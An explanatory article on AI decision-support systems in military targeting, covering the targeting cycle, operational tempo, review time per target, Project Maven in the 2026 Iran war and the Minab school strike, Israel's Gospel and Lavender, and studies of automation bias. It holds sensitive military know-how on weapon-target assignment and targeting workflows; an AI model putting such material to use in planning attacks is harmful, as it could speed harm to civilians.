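# International Norms for AI Decision-Support in Military Operations and for Operational Tempo

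## Decision-support systems, operational tempo and the kinds of international norm

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, estimate what a strike would do and suggest plans to commanders. A person reads the output of these decision-support systems and decides what to do. The advice affects whom a force attacks, and it arrives faster than a human staff could produce it. Yet diplomats working on military AI have spent most of their effort on weapons that attack by themselves, and much less on software that only advises. The international norms on decision-support systems are the rules and promises, some of them legally binding, by which states try to keep human judgement in these decisions.

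### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to give a military decision-maker information, predictions or recommendations, but does not itself apply force. A car's navigation app is a civilian example of decision support, since it proposes a route but leaves the driving to the driver. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, commissioned a study of the military systems from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The study, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, insists that these systems do not make decisions. A commander who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision and is responsible for it, but may have given it little thought.

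Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is of this older kind, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn from examples. They may label an object a missile because it resembles the missiles in their training data, and the user may have no good way to find out which similarities led to the label.

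*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes between outputs that describe, predict and recommend. For example, "this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle" is a description, "it will reach the bridge by noon" is a prediction, and "strike it with artillery now" is a recommendation. One product may produce all three kinds of output or only some of them.

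Targeting involves several functions. Sensor fusion combines data from sources that reveal little separately. For example, a radar picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road, and a camera trained on the same spot shows that it is a tank. Detection software searches such data for objects of interest, either by looking for the signature of a known type of equipment or by flagging departures from a baseline of normal activity.

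Software that nominates targets goes further by proposing a particular building or person for attack. When the target is a person, the evidence is often indirect. Someone who receives far more calls than anyone else in a suspected network may be its leader or the local pharmacist. Wood and colleagues grant that software for processing intelligence can make the same mistake, but they treat nomination separately because it lets people hand over to software the question of who might live or die.

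To estimate civilian harm, software models what a given weapon would do to a given target and its surroundings. Older tools account poorly for movement and can overlook a passing bus.

Matching weapons to targets is the decision-support task closest to pure mathematics. In the usual formulation, the program multiplies each target's value by the chance that at least one weapon destroys it, and looks for the assignment with the highest total. Suppose a force has two missiles, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success, and faces a rocket launcher and a supply truck. Firing both missiles at the launcher gives a 91 per cent chance of destroying it. If planners have rated the launcher at four times the value of the truck, that option scores 3.64 and firing one missile at each target scores 3.50, so the software recommends firing both at the launcher. If they rate the launcher at three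 times the value of the truck, the scores become 2.73 and 2.80, and the software recommends one missile for each target. The recommendation therefore depends on the planners' choice of rating, even though the arithmetic is exact.

Finally, software can recommend courses of action, meaning whole plans that set out which units move where, in what order and with what weapons, and that estimate the likely losses. Even a routine plan may contain hundreds of steps. A command system can combine several of these functions in one interface, and the commander may then see only the finished plan, without the separate judgements that people used to make in producing it.

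### One target, from plan to strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving targets to attacking them and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense it to four phases, while NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six. In practice the phases overlap, and forces also return to earlier ones. One hypothetical target would be a truck-mounted rocket launcher that an enemy keeps in a warehouse at the edge of a town, next to a bakery.

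Phase one starts before anyone knows about the launcher. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, which might include rocket artillery, and the commander of the joint force sets objectives. An annex to the operation plan lists who may approve what. Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful AI support for such high-level aims is still mostly an aspiration.

Phase two is target development, where software has the most to offer. A fusion tool links a drone's video to radio traffic near the warehouse, a detection model labels the shape inside the warehouse as a launcher, and a nomination tool moves the site up a list. Analysts build a file on the site, which goes to a Target Validation Board chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board decides whether the launcher is a valid target, and this is the first point at which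 a person signs. If the site had turned out to be a clinic, it would belong on the no-strike list.

In phase three, specialists work out how to attack. Software can compare weapons and estimate the harm to the bakery and anyone in it. It may also suggest a smaller warhead or a strike when the street is empty. NATO has certified analysts estimate collateral damage using the American method, and describes the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. This phase produces a draft list of priorities.

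The commander gives the second signature in phase four by approving that list, which then becomes a formal order to the subordinate commands. Ranking software may have determined the launcher's place on the list.

Phase five is the mission itself. Air planners assign an aircraft while tracking software follows the launcher. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated what NATO calls target engagement authority, must approve the engagement. Those carrying out the strike should still cancel or suspend it if the target proves not to be military, or if they now expect excessive harm to civilians. In phase six, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and staff advise the commander whether to strike again.

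The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is used against a target that the force knows about and has time to study. If the launcher drives out of the warehouse unexpectedly, the staff switch to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. They must then finish any remaining checks while the launcher moves. They still need the same approvals but have less time between them. A fast recommendation is most useful to a commander in dynamic targeting, when the commander also has the least chance to examine it.

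### The same launcher and an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose the force, instead of planning a strike on the warehouse, sends up a munition that circles over the district for two hours with a stored profile of rocket launchers. When the truck comes out, the munition's sensors match it to the profile and the munition dives. People approved a type of target, an area and a length of time beforehand, but nobody approves the attack on this particular truck.

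With decision-support, a person makes each decision. If a detection tool mistakes a baker's van for a launcher, the van is hit only if someone accepts the label. When an autonomous munition's software makes the same mistake, the munition hits the van unless something stops it. Safeguards for the munition therefore concentrate on limits set before launch and on means of stopping it. Safety in decision-support depends almost entirely on whether users can question the output and actually do so.

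The use of AI does not distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. Some writers class landmines, which contain no AI, as autonomous weapons. The boundary can also run within a single system. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. They also warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator approves everything it proposes.

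### Tempo and the decision loop

The US Army defines tempo as the speed and rhythm of operations over time with respect to the enemy (cited in The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance*, 2019). A force that acts every hour therefore has a high tempo against an opponent that acts daily and a low one against an opponent that acts every ten minutes. For human control, the force's speed relative to its own ability to check what it is doing also matters. Operational tempo is thus the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent and to its own capacity for review.

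The cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Observing is gathering information, and orienting is making sense of it, which people do through their own experience and prejudices. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. *The OODA Loop, Pt. 2* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013) quotes Boyd's advice to work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's loop.

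If the launcher needs fifteen minutes to leave the warehouse, fire and hide, a force that takes twenty-five minutes from sighting to strike will hit an empty road, or someone who has parked there since. A force that takes ten minutes can hit the launcher before it disappears. The same applies to whole campaigns. If one side completes three loops while the other completes one, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. In air defence the whole loop may last seconds.

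Military teaching encourages speed as a habit. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Being Faster*, a chapter of its manual on tactics, tells Marines to feel guilty when idle. An older Marine handbook, which the Marine Corps Association's *Fundamentals of Maneuver Warfare* reprints in part, urges commanders to decide faster than the enemy but adds that this does not mean making rash decisions or incomplete plans.

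Decision-support shortens some steps of the loop more than others. It speeds up observing and orienting by sifting raw intelligence, and it helps with deciding by generating and ranking options. It does not make a person read a file or think about it any faster. Review time is the time a person has, or takes, to examine one recommendation before approving or rejecting it. An officer who receives twelve recommendations an hour can spend five minutes on each, but only one minute if sixty arrive. The force can then add reviewers, let a queue build up or accept less thorough review.

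A force could instead use the time saved for review. If software finishes in ten minutes an analysis that used to take fifty, and the launcher is not about to move, the officer has forty more minutes to look for civilians in the bakery. The ICRC notes in its observations on Holland Michel's study that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. Command policy, not the software, determines whether a force uses the saved time for review or for the next target.

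### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military domain* confirms that it applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. Three of its rules apply directly to targeting.

- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
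- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

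Distinction requires the attacker to determine whether the object in the warehouse is a launcher. Proportionality requires weighing the military advantage of destroying it against the expected harm to people in the bakery. Precautions cover the choice of warhead and the time of the strike.

### Kinds of international norm

States can put a rule about decision-support into several forms, which differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

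| Kind of norm | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have consented to it | Legal responsibility: the state must stop and make reparation |
| UN General Assembly resolution | In general no state; it recommends | Political criticism |
| Political commitment | Endorsing states, but not in law | Loss of credibility with the other endorsers |
| Confidence-building measure | Depends on the document that contains it | Suspicion, and legal responsibility if a treaty contains it |
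| National rule | The state's own forces and officials | Discipline or prosecution at home |

A treaty carries the most legal weight and is the hardest to agree on. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a new protocol. Once adopted, a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Customary law also binds states that never signed the relevant treaty. It develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are all customary law.

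The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and every UN member has a seat. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that some governments favour it for these reasons. Its resolutions can call for reports and meetings, and over the years they can help to show what states accept as law. They do not bind members, except on matters such as the UN's own budget.

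A political commitment is a public undertaking that is not legally binding. Governments can adopt one quickly, without ratification, and abandon it just as quickly. The documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are political commitments. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes them as texts that states can choose whether to endorse.

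Confidence-building measures are meant to lower the risk that one state misreads another. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. States can include these measures in a treaty or an informal understanding.

National rules include military doctrine, rules of engagement and standards for buying equipment. They affect the officers who use decision-support systems more directly than anything agreed internationally, because they come down the chain of command. However, other governments usually cannot enforce them, and the state that wrote them can change them alone. The rules must at least meet the requirements of humanitarian law. NATO, for example, accepts that its targeting guidance may be stricter than the law but never more permissive. Rules differ even between close allies. The United States defines a "target" more narrowly than NATO does, and has formally reserved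 the right to follow its own doctrine when it takes part in NATO targeting.

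## How AI decision-support speeds up targeting

Software speeds up targeting mostly by shortening the clerical work before a decision. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a March 2026 interview with Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven. Cukor said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Once the gathering takes minutes, possible targets reach the officers who must approve them much sooner.

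### Where the time is saved

Project Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects of interest. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. American commands and NATO allies now use the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence, possible targets and available weapons on one map. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

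To target the rocket launcher in the warehouse without a platform like Maven, one analyst watches the drone's video while another reads intercepted radio traffic on a separate terminal, and somebody may have to carry printouts between them. A third person then works out which aircraft could reach the place in time. With Maven, the video and the radio traffic appear on the same map, with a yellow box around the launcher for an analyst to check. An algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft and artillery that could attack. The user picks one and sends the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to take eight or nine systems. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, passing on the data for a target took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute.

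AI decision-support software does some work that nobody did before. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. Software that searches all of this material saves analysts little time on images they would not have viewed anyway, but it gives them many more possible targets to consider.

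Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's model Claude was merged with Maven in late 2024. Commanders can ask the combined system for a list of, say, radar stations ranked by importance. After a strike, it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite intelligence told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures but gives no measurements to support them.

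Other steps have changed less. Aircraft still have to be fuelled, armed and flown. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya describes how US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, turns its war plan into aircraft orders, typically planned two days ahead. The command also keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and separate lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Maven can fetch a record from such a database in seconds. But the record is only as accurate as its last update, and checking whether a building has changed its use may take new pictures, a source on the ground or a call to another agency.

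Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, published a book in 2021 that described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Lavender* reproduces the passage. Sariel proposed a machine that could produce thousands of possible targets during a war. Such a machine speeds up finding targets but worsens the bottleneck in approving them, unless the force also changes how it approves targets. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, expected commanders to want several people to cross-check a machine's proposals, which would occupy many analysts and cancel part of the time saved.

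### How much time each target gets

The time available for reviewing one target follows from simple division:

**review time per target = reviewers × working seconds ÷ targets**

In a hypothetical command, ten officers each spend 12 hours reviewing targets, a total of 120 hours. If the software and the analysts send them 1,000 targets, they have 7.2 minutes for each. If 3,000 targets arrive, they have 2.4 minutes for each, and the command would need thirty officers to get back to 7.2 minutes.

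The actual time per target will be less than 432 seconds because officers also eat, answer the phone and wait for images to load. If two of the ten officers must examine every target, the 432 seconds fall to 216 per examination. But officers need not spend the same time on every target. If 900 of the 1,000 are plain cases, such as missile batteries in open desert, and take two minutes each, that leaves 54 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if someone identifies the difficult cases beforehand, and a school wrongly listed in the database as a barracks would look like a plain case.

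A count of strikes does not show how long review took either, because a force that attacks 1,000 places in a day may have studied many of them for years. Applying the formula to a real campaign requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets, when they did so and how many proposals they rejected, and armed forces rarely publish this information.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of what Maven can do comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, used them to develop the system, starting with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) compares the result with the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps matched that cell's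 performance with about 20 people, down from more than 2,000 in 2003.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study covers how the Army and the companies built the software. It deliberately leaves out operational details, including how the team measured performance and how often either cell picked the wrong target. An exercise also differs from a war, in which the enemy hides and civilians live among the targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the study for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the study compares the number of staff needed for equal performance. The labour saving is large, but readers can infer little from it about how carefully the twenty people checked each target.

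Probasco reports that Army leaders wanted to go further and have firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. She does not say how many people would share that work. If all twenty members of the cell did nothing but review targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large war in which Maven was central to US targeting. CSIS puts the number of targets on the first day at more than 1,000. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports the next total, which Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, gave on 11 March. Klare cites a White House count from April.

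| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| 28 February to 11 March | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Admiral Cooper said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the tools. The next day, at a Palantir conference, Stanley described how Maven identified the unit best placed to strike and generated plans of attack. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of one strike said that staff in earlier wars took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but that before the attack on Iran, staff using Maven did much of that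 work in several minutes.

Maven's contribution to the pace is harder to determine. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it arrived at the earlier capacity. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has in range and how many targets it had on file when the war began. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026). The official totals do not include the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot work out the review time.

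### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Investigators have examined this strike more closely than any other alleged failure of AI-supported targeting.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the two and each had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A US analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets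 for the first day.

The officials who described the internal investigation to Bloomberg cited many small failures rather than a single large one. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise the target list. Some people at Centcom relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials could not say where that expectation came from. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

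Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Klare recounts that in March officials had also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and had blamed human error. Nobody has reported that an algorithm mistook a playground for a parade ground. The mistake was already in the record, and the software passed it on to people, some of whom thought the software had checked it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. It has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the work.

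More review time helps when the reviewer can use it to look at evidence that the recommendation does not already rest on. In the case of the school, a reviewer with seven minutes and a recent satellite image might well have seen the football pitch, while one with only the database entry could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. The officials were unsure whether a check by the civilian-harm team would have been enough to save the school.

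All of this comes from anonymous officials. A UN fact-finding mission separately concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own report, which officials described months ago as nearly complete. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported plans to delay it, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, listed the cause of the strike among the things the Pentagon had still not disclosed.

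Less is known about an earlier case. In February 2024 Centcom's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of American strikes in Iraq and elsewhere in the region. The monitoring group Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. There were reports of up to three civilian deaths in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty but has not said whether the software played any part in it.

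### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in the war in Gaza have become the standard examples in debates on military AI. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender deals with people. Accounts conflict on what the systems do and how carefully officers checked their output.

The facts about the Gospel are less contested. The IDF first used it in a 2021 operation in Gaza. It combines data from many sources and suggests objects that may belong to an armed group, which an analyst then investigates. According to press reports, it produced about 200 targets in that conflict. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an after-action report that found a weakness in the system's training. The developers had plenty of examples of targets but none of the cases analysts had rejected,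 because the military had not kept them. A model trained this way will tend to misidentify harmless objects as targets, such as an ordinary warehouse as a rocket store.

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The organisation bases this partly on a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or a closely related tool. Such a tool identifies features shared by people the military already suspects, then searches the rest of the population for them. Sariel's book mentions being in a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones and addresses, which civilians who flee their homes during a war also do. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person counts as a possible target,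 so a lower threshold means more names to check.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked tens of thousands of people. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one intelligence source says that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the report, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence during the early stages of the war.

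A rough calculation shows why an army might spend only seconds reviewing each name. If ten officers working 12-hour days had to review a hypothetical list of 30,000 names, they would need about a day and a half at 20 seconds per name, or 83 days at 20 minutes per name. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

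The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a person's presence in the database is never enough to justify targeting them. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike, with a separate assessment of civilian harm for each attack.

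Neither side has produced records that would settle the dispute. +972's sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify them. The IDF's statement describes what its rules require, and the sources describe what they say officers did in the first weeks, so both could be accurate if officers skipped steps. The denial that any tool predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, though Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used such tools, or what other intelligence it combined them with. Drawing on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think that the account of officers having only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the blame would shift from hurried reviewers to the people who set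 the threshold, but the individual checks would be no more thorough. The 20-second figure is best treated as one insider's account of their own practice, not as an average for the army.

According to Washington Post reporting carried by the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. An internal audit also found that some of the tools for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. This makes review harder for whoever signs second, because a senior officer who did not know that a phrase had gone through faulty translation software would have no particular reason to ask for someone to listen to the recording.

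Other armies use comparable software, but less is publicly known about its effects. Kahn and colleagues note that Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield data and offer recommendations.

### The military case for speed

Some targets must be struck quickly. After Israel killed a commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad in 2019, two men prepared to fire rockets in response. Data analysts using special software spotted the preparations, and Israeli forces struck the launchers before they could fire, according to the IDF's *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?* (2021). This is the army's account of its own success, but the logic is sound, because a long review when a launcher is about to fire endangers the people in the rockets' path.

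The same reasoning applies to whole missile forces. Klare reports that US officials value Maven because it let them hit Iranian forces again before those forces could recover. By 10 March, according to Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent since the start of the war. These figures don't isolate AI's contribution, since Iran was also using up its missiles and losing launchers that planners had identified as targets long before. But commanders hope faster targeting will produce this kind of fall, leaving fewer missiles for air defences to stop.

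AI decision-support also appeals to militaries because it lets them use smaller staffs. A targeting cell of twenty people costs less than one of two thousand and is easier to move and hide. A command could instead keep all two thousand people and assign most of them to check targets, but an army that buys Maven to reduce staff is unlikely to do so.

The claim that matters most for civilians is that faster software also gives commanders better information. This is plausible, since Maven can show the civilian population near a target on the same screen as the target. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". The IDF argues that an analyst who can bring together more of what the army already knows will make fewer mistakes. It has not published figures that would let outsiders test this.

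To track the evacuation of northern Gaza in October 2023, the Israeli army used location data from more than a million mobile phones. It divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each on a map according to how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the map influenced what actions they could take in an area and which weapons they could use. Without it, commanders would have had to guess how many people remained. But cell towers locate phones only approximately, and Israel had cut the electricity people used to charge them. Human Rights Watch warns that a block could have looked empty when families were still there but their phones were dead.

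## What human approval is worth under time pressure

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot presumably held for the school in Minab too, which means somebody approved that target. Human approval is a person's formal authorisation of an action, and it is recorded the same way whether the person studied the evidence for an hour or simply accepted the system's recommendation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that a person with a formal place "in the loop" must also be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result.

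Human approval improves on the software only if the reviewer is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. A reviewer who approves everything or refuses at random adds nothing. Researchers have measured how well people tell good advice from bad, but they have mostly tested students, members of the public and doctors, and rarely soldiers.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine, or ignore it

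Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to approve a strike on a baker's van that software has labelled a launcher, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and took the absence of a warning as reassurance, would have made the second kind of error. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. It attributes them to a mixture of human and machine failures, including errors in the automatic identification of aircraft and a habit of relying on the automated settings.

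Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having reason to trust it over their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So teaching officers to distrust software in general would not make civilians safe.

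Even a reviewer who neither obeys nor ignores the machine may anchor on its answer, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. Researchers measure this with a simple ratio:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose an officer expects a strike on a warehouse to endanger ten civilians, the software estimates two, and the officer settles on six. The officer has given the software's estimate a weight of (6 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 0.5. That would be sensible if the estimate drew on as much information as the officer had, but dangerous if it left out a nearby bakery. An officer who sees the software's figure before forming a view has no initial estimate to compare it with.

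An option can also look plausible just because a machine picked it. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Almost nobody chose person C unaided. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, more than chose anyone else. Some explained their choice by saying that an advanced AI could not be wrong.

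Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the software. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* worried about this, especially for younger colleagues, and one expected to stop checking the output altogether. The interviews did not measure whether doctors had actually lost skill. But an army could face the same problem once the analysts who learned to read drone video by eye have retired and their successors have only ever confirmed the software's detections.

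Some interfaces give the reviewer little to judge. In the earlier example of two missiles, a screen that displayed only the winning plan would not show how narrowly it won or that a somewhat lower rating for the launcher would have reversed the result.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people decide, and how responsible they feel, when software narrows their choice. Their 274 participants supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies and had seven seconds in each to pick one of six actions. For some participants, the software greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. People with a single action left decided faster and more accurately, because the simulated software always kept the right one until the last round, when every action led to a crash. They also felt less responsible for that crash. Participants could always reject all the actions but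 did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because rejecting them did nothing to save the drone.

Having two actions to choose from was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. A designer could exploit this by adding a hopeless second option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

Giving people more explanation of an AI's output does not reliably improve their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations changed how much people relied on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that people were best at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

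### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. They invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to complete a survey for a small amount of course credit, and 236 did.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with limits of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the harder rounds, one feature could be completely hidden. After answering, the cadets received advice and could keep or change their answer.

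The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and was randomly right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, cadets received no advice and could not change their answer.

The comparison group came from the earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25. They therefore compared the cadets with young, educated people from countries including China, Russia and France, not with the American public.

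The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

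By either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the comparison group. The adjusted estimates control for practice scores, trust in AI, AI background, age and sex. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the comparison group, do not overlap. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but this description had little effect on the comparison group.

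The last row of the table, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, is hard to interpret. The AI was right about half the time, so 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper notes that its measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Similarly, wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. The comparison group did little better than chance in practice, so many of its members may have had no correct answer to abandon, and the real difference in susceptibility could be larger.

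The experiment does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets choose a military career and pass a selection process, and they took the survey three years after the comparison group, when chatbots had become common. The 3.9 per cent figure is based on only 20 errors by cadets. The design also could not detect failures to act when a system gives no warning. Because everyone responded within seconds and the main analysis left out the harder rounds, the results do not show what a longer review would have achieved.

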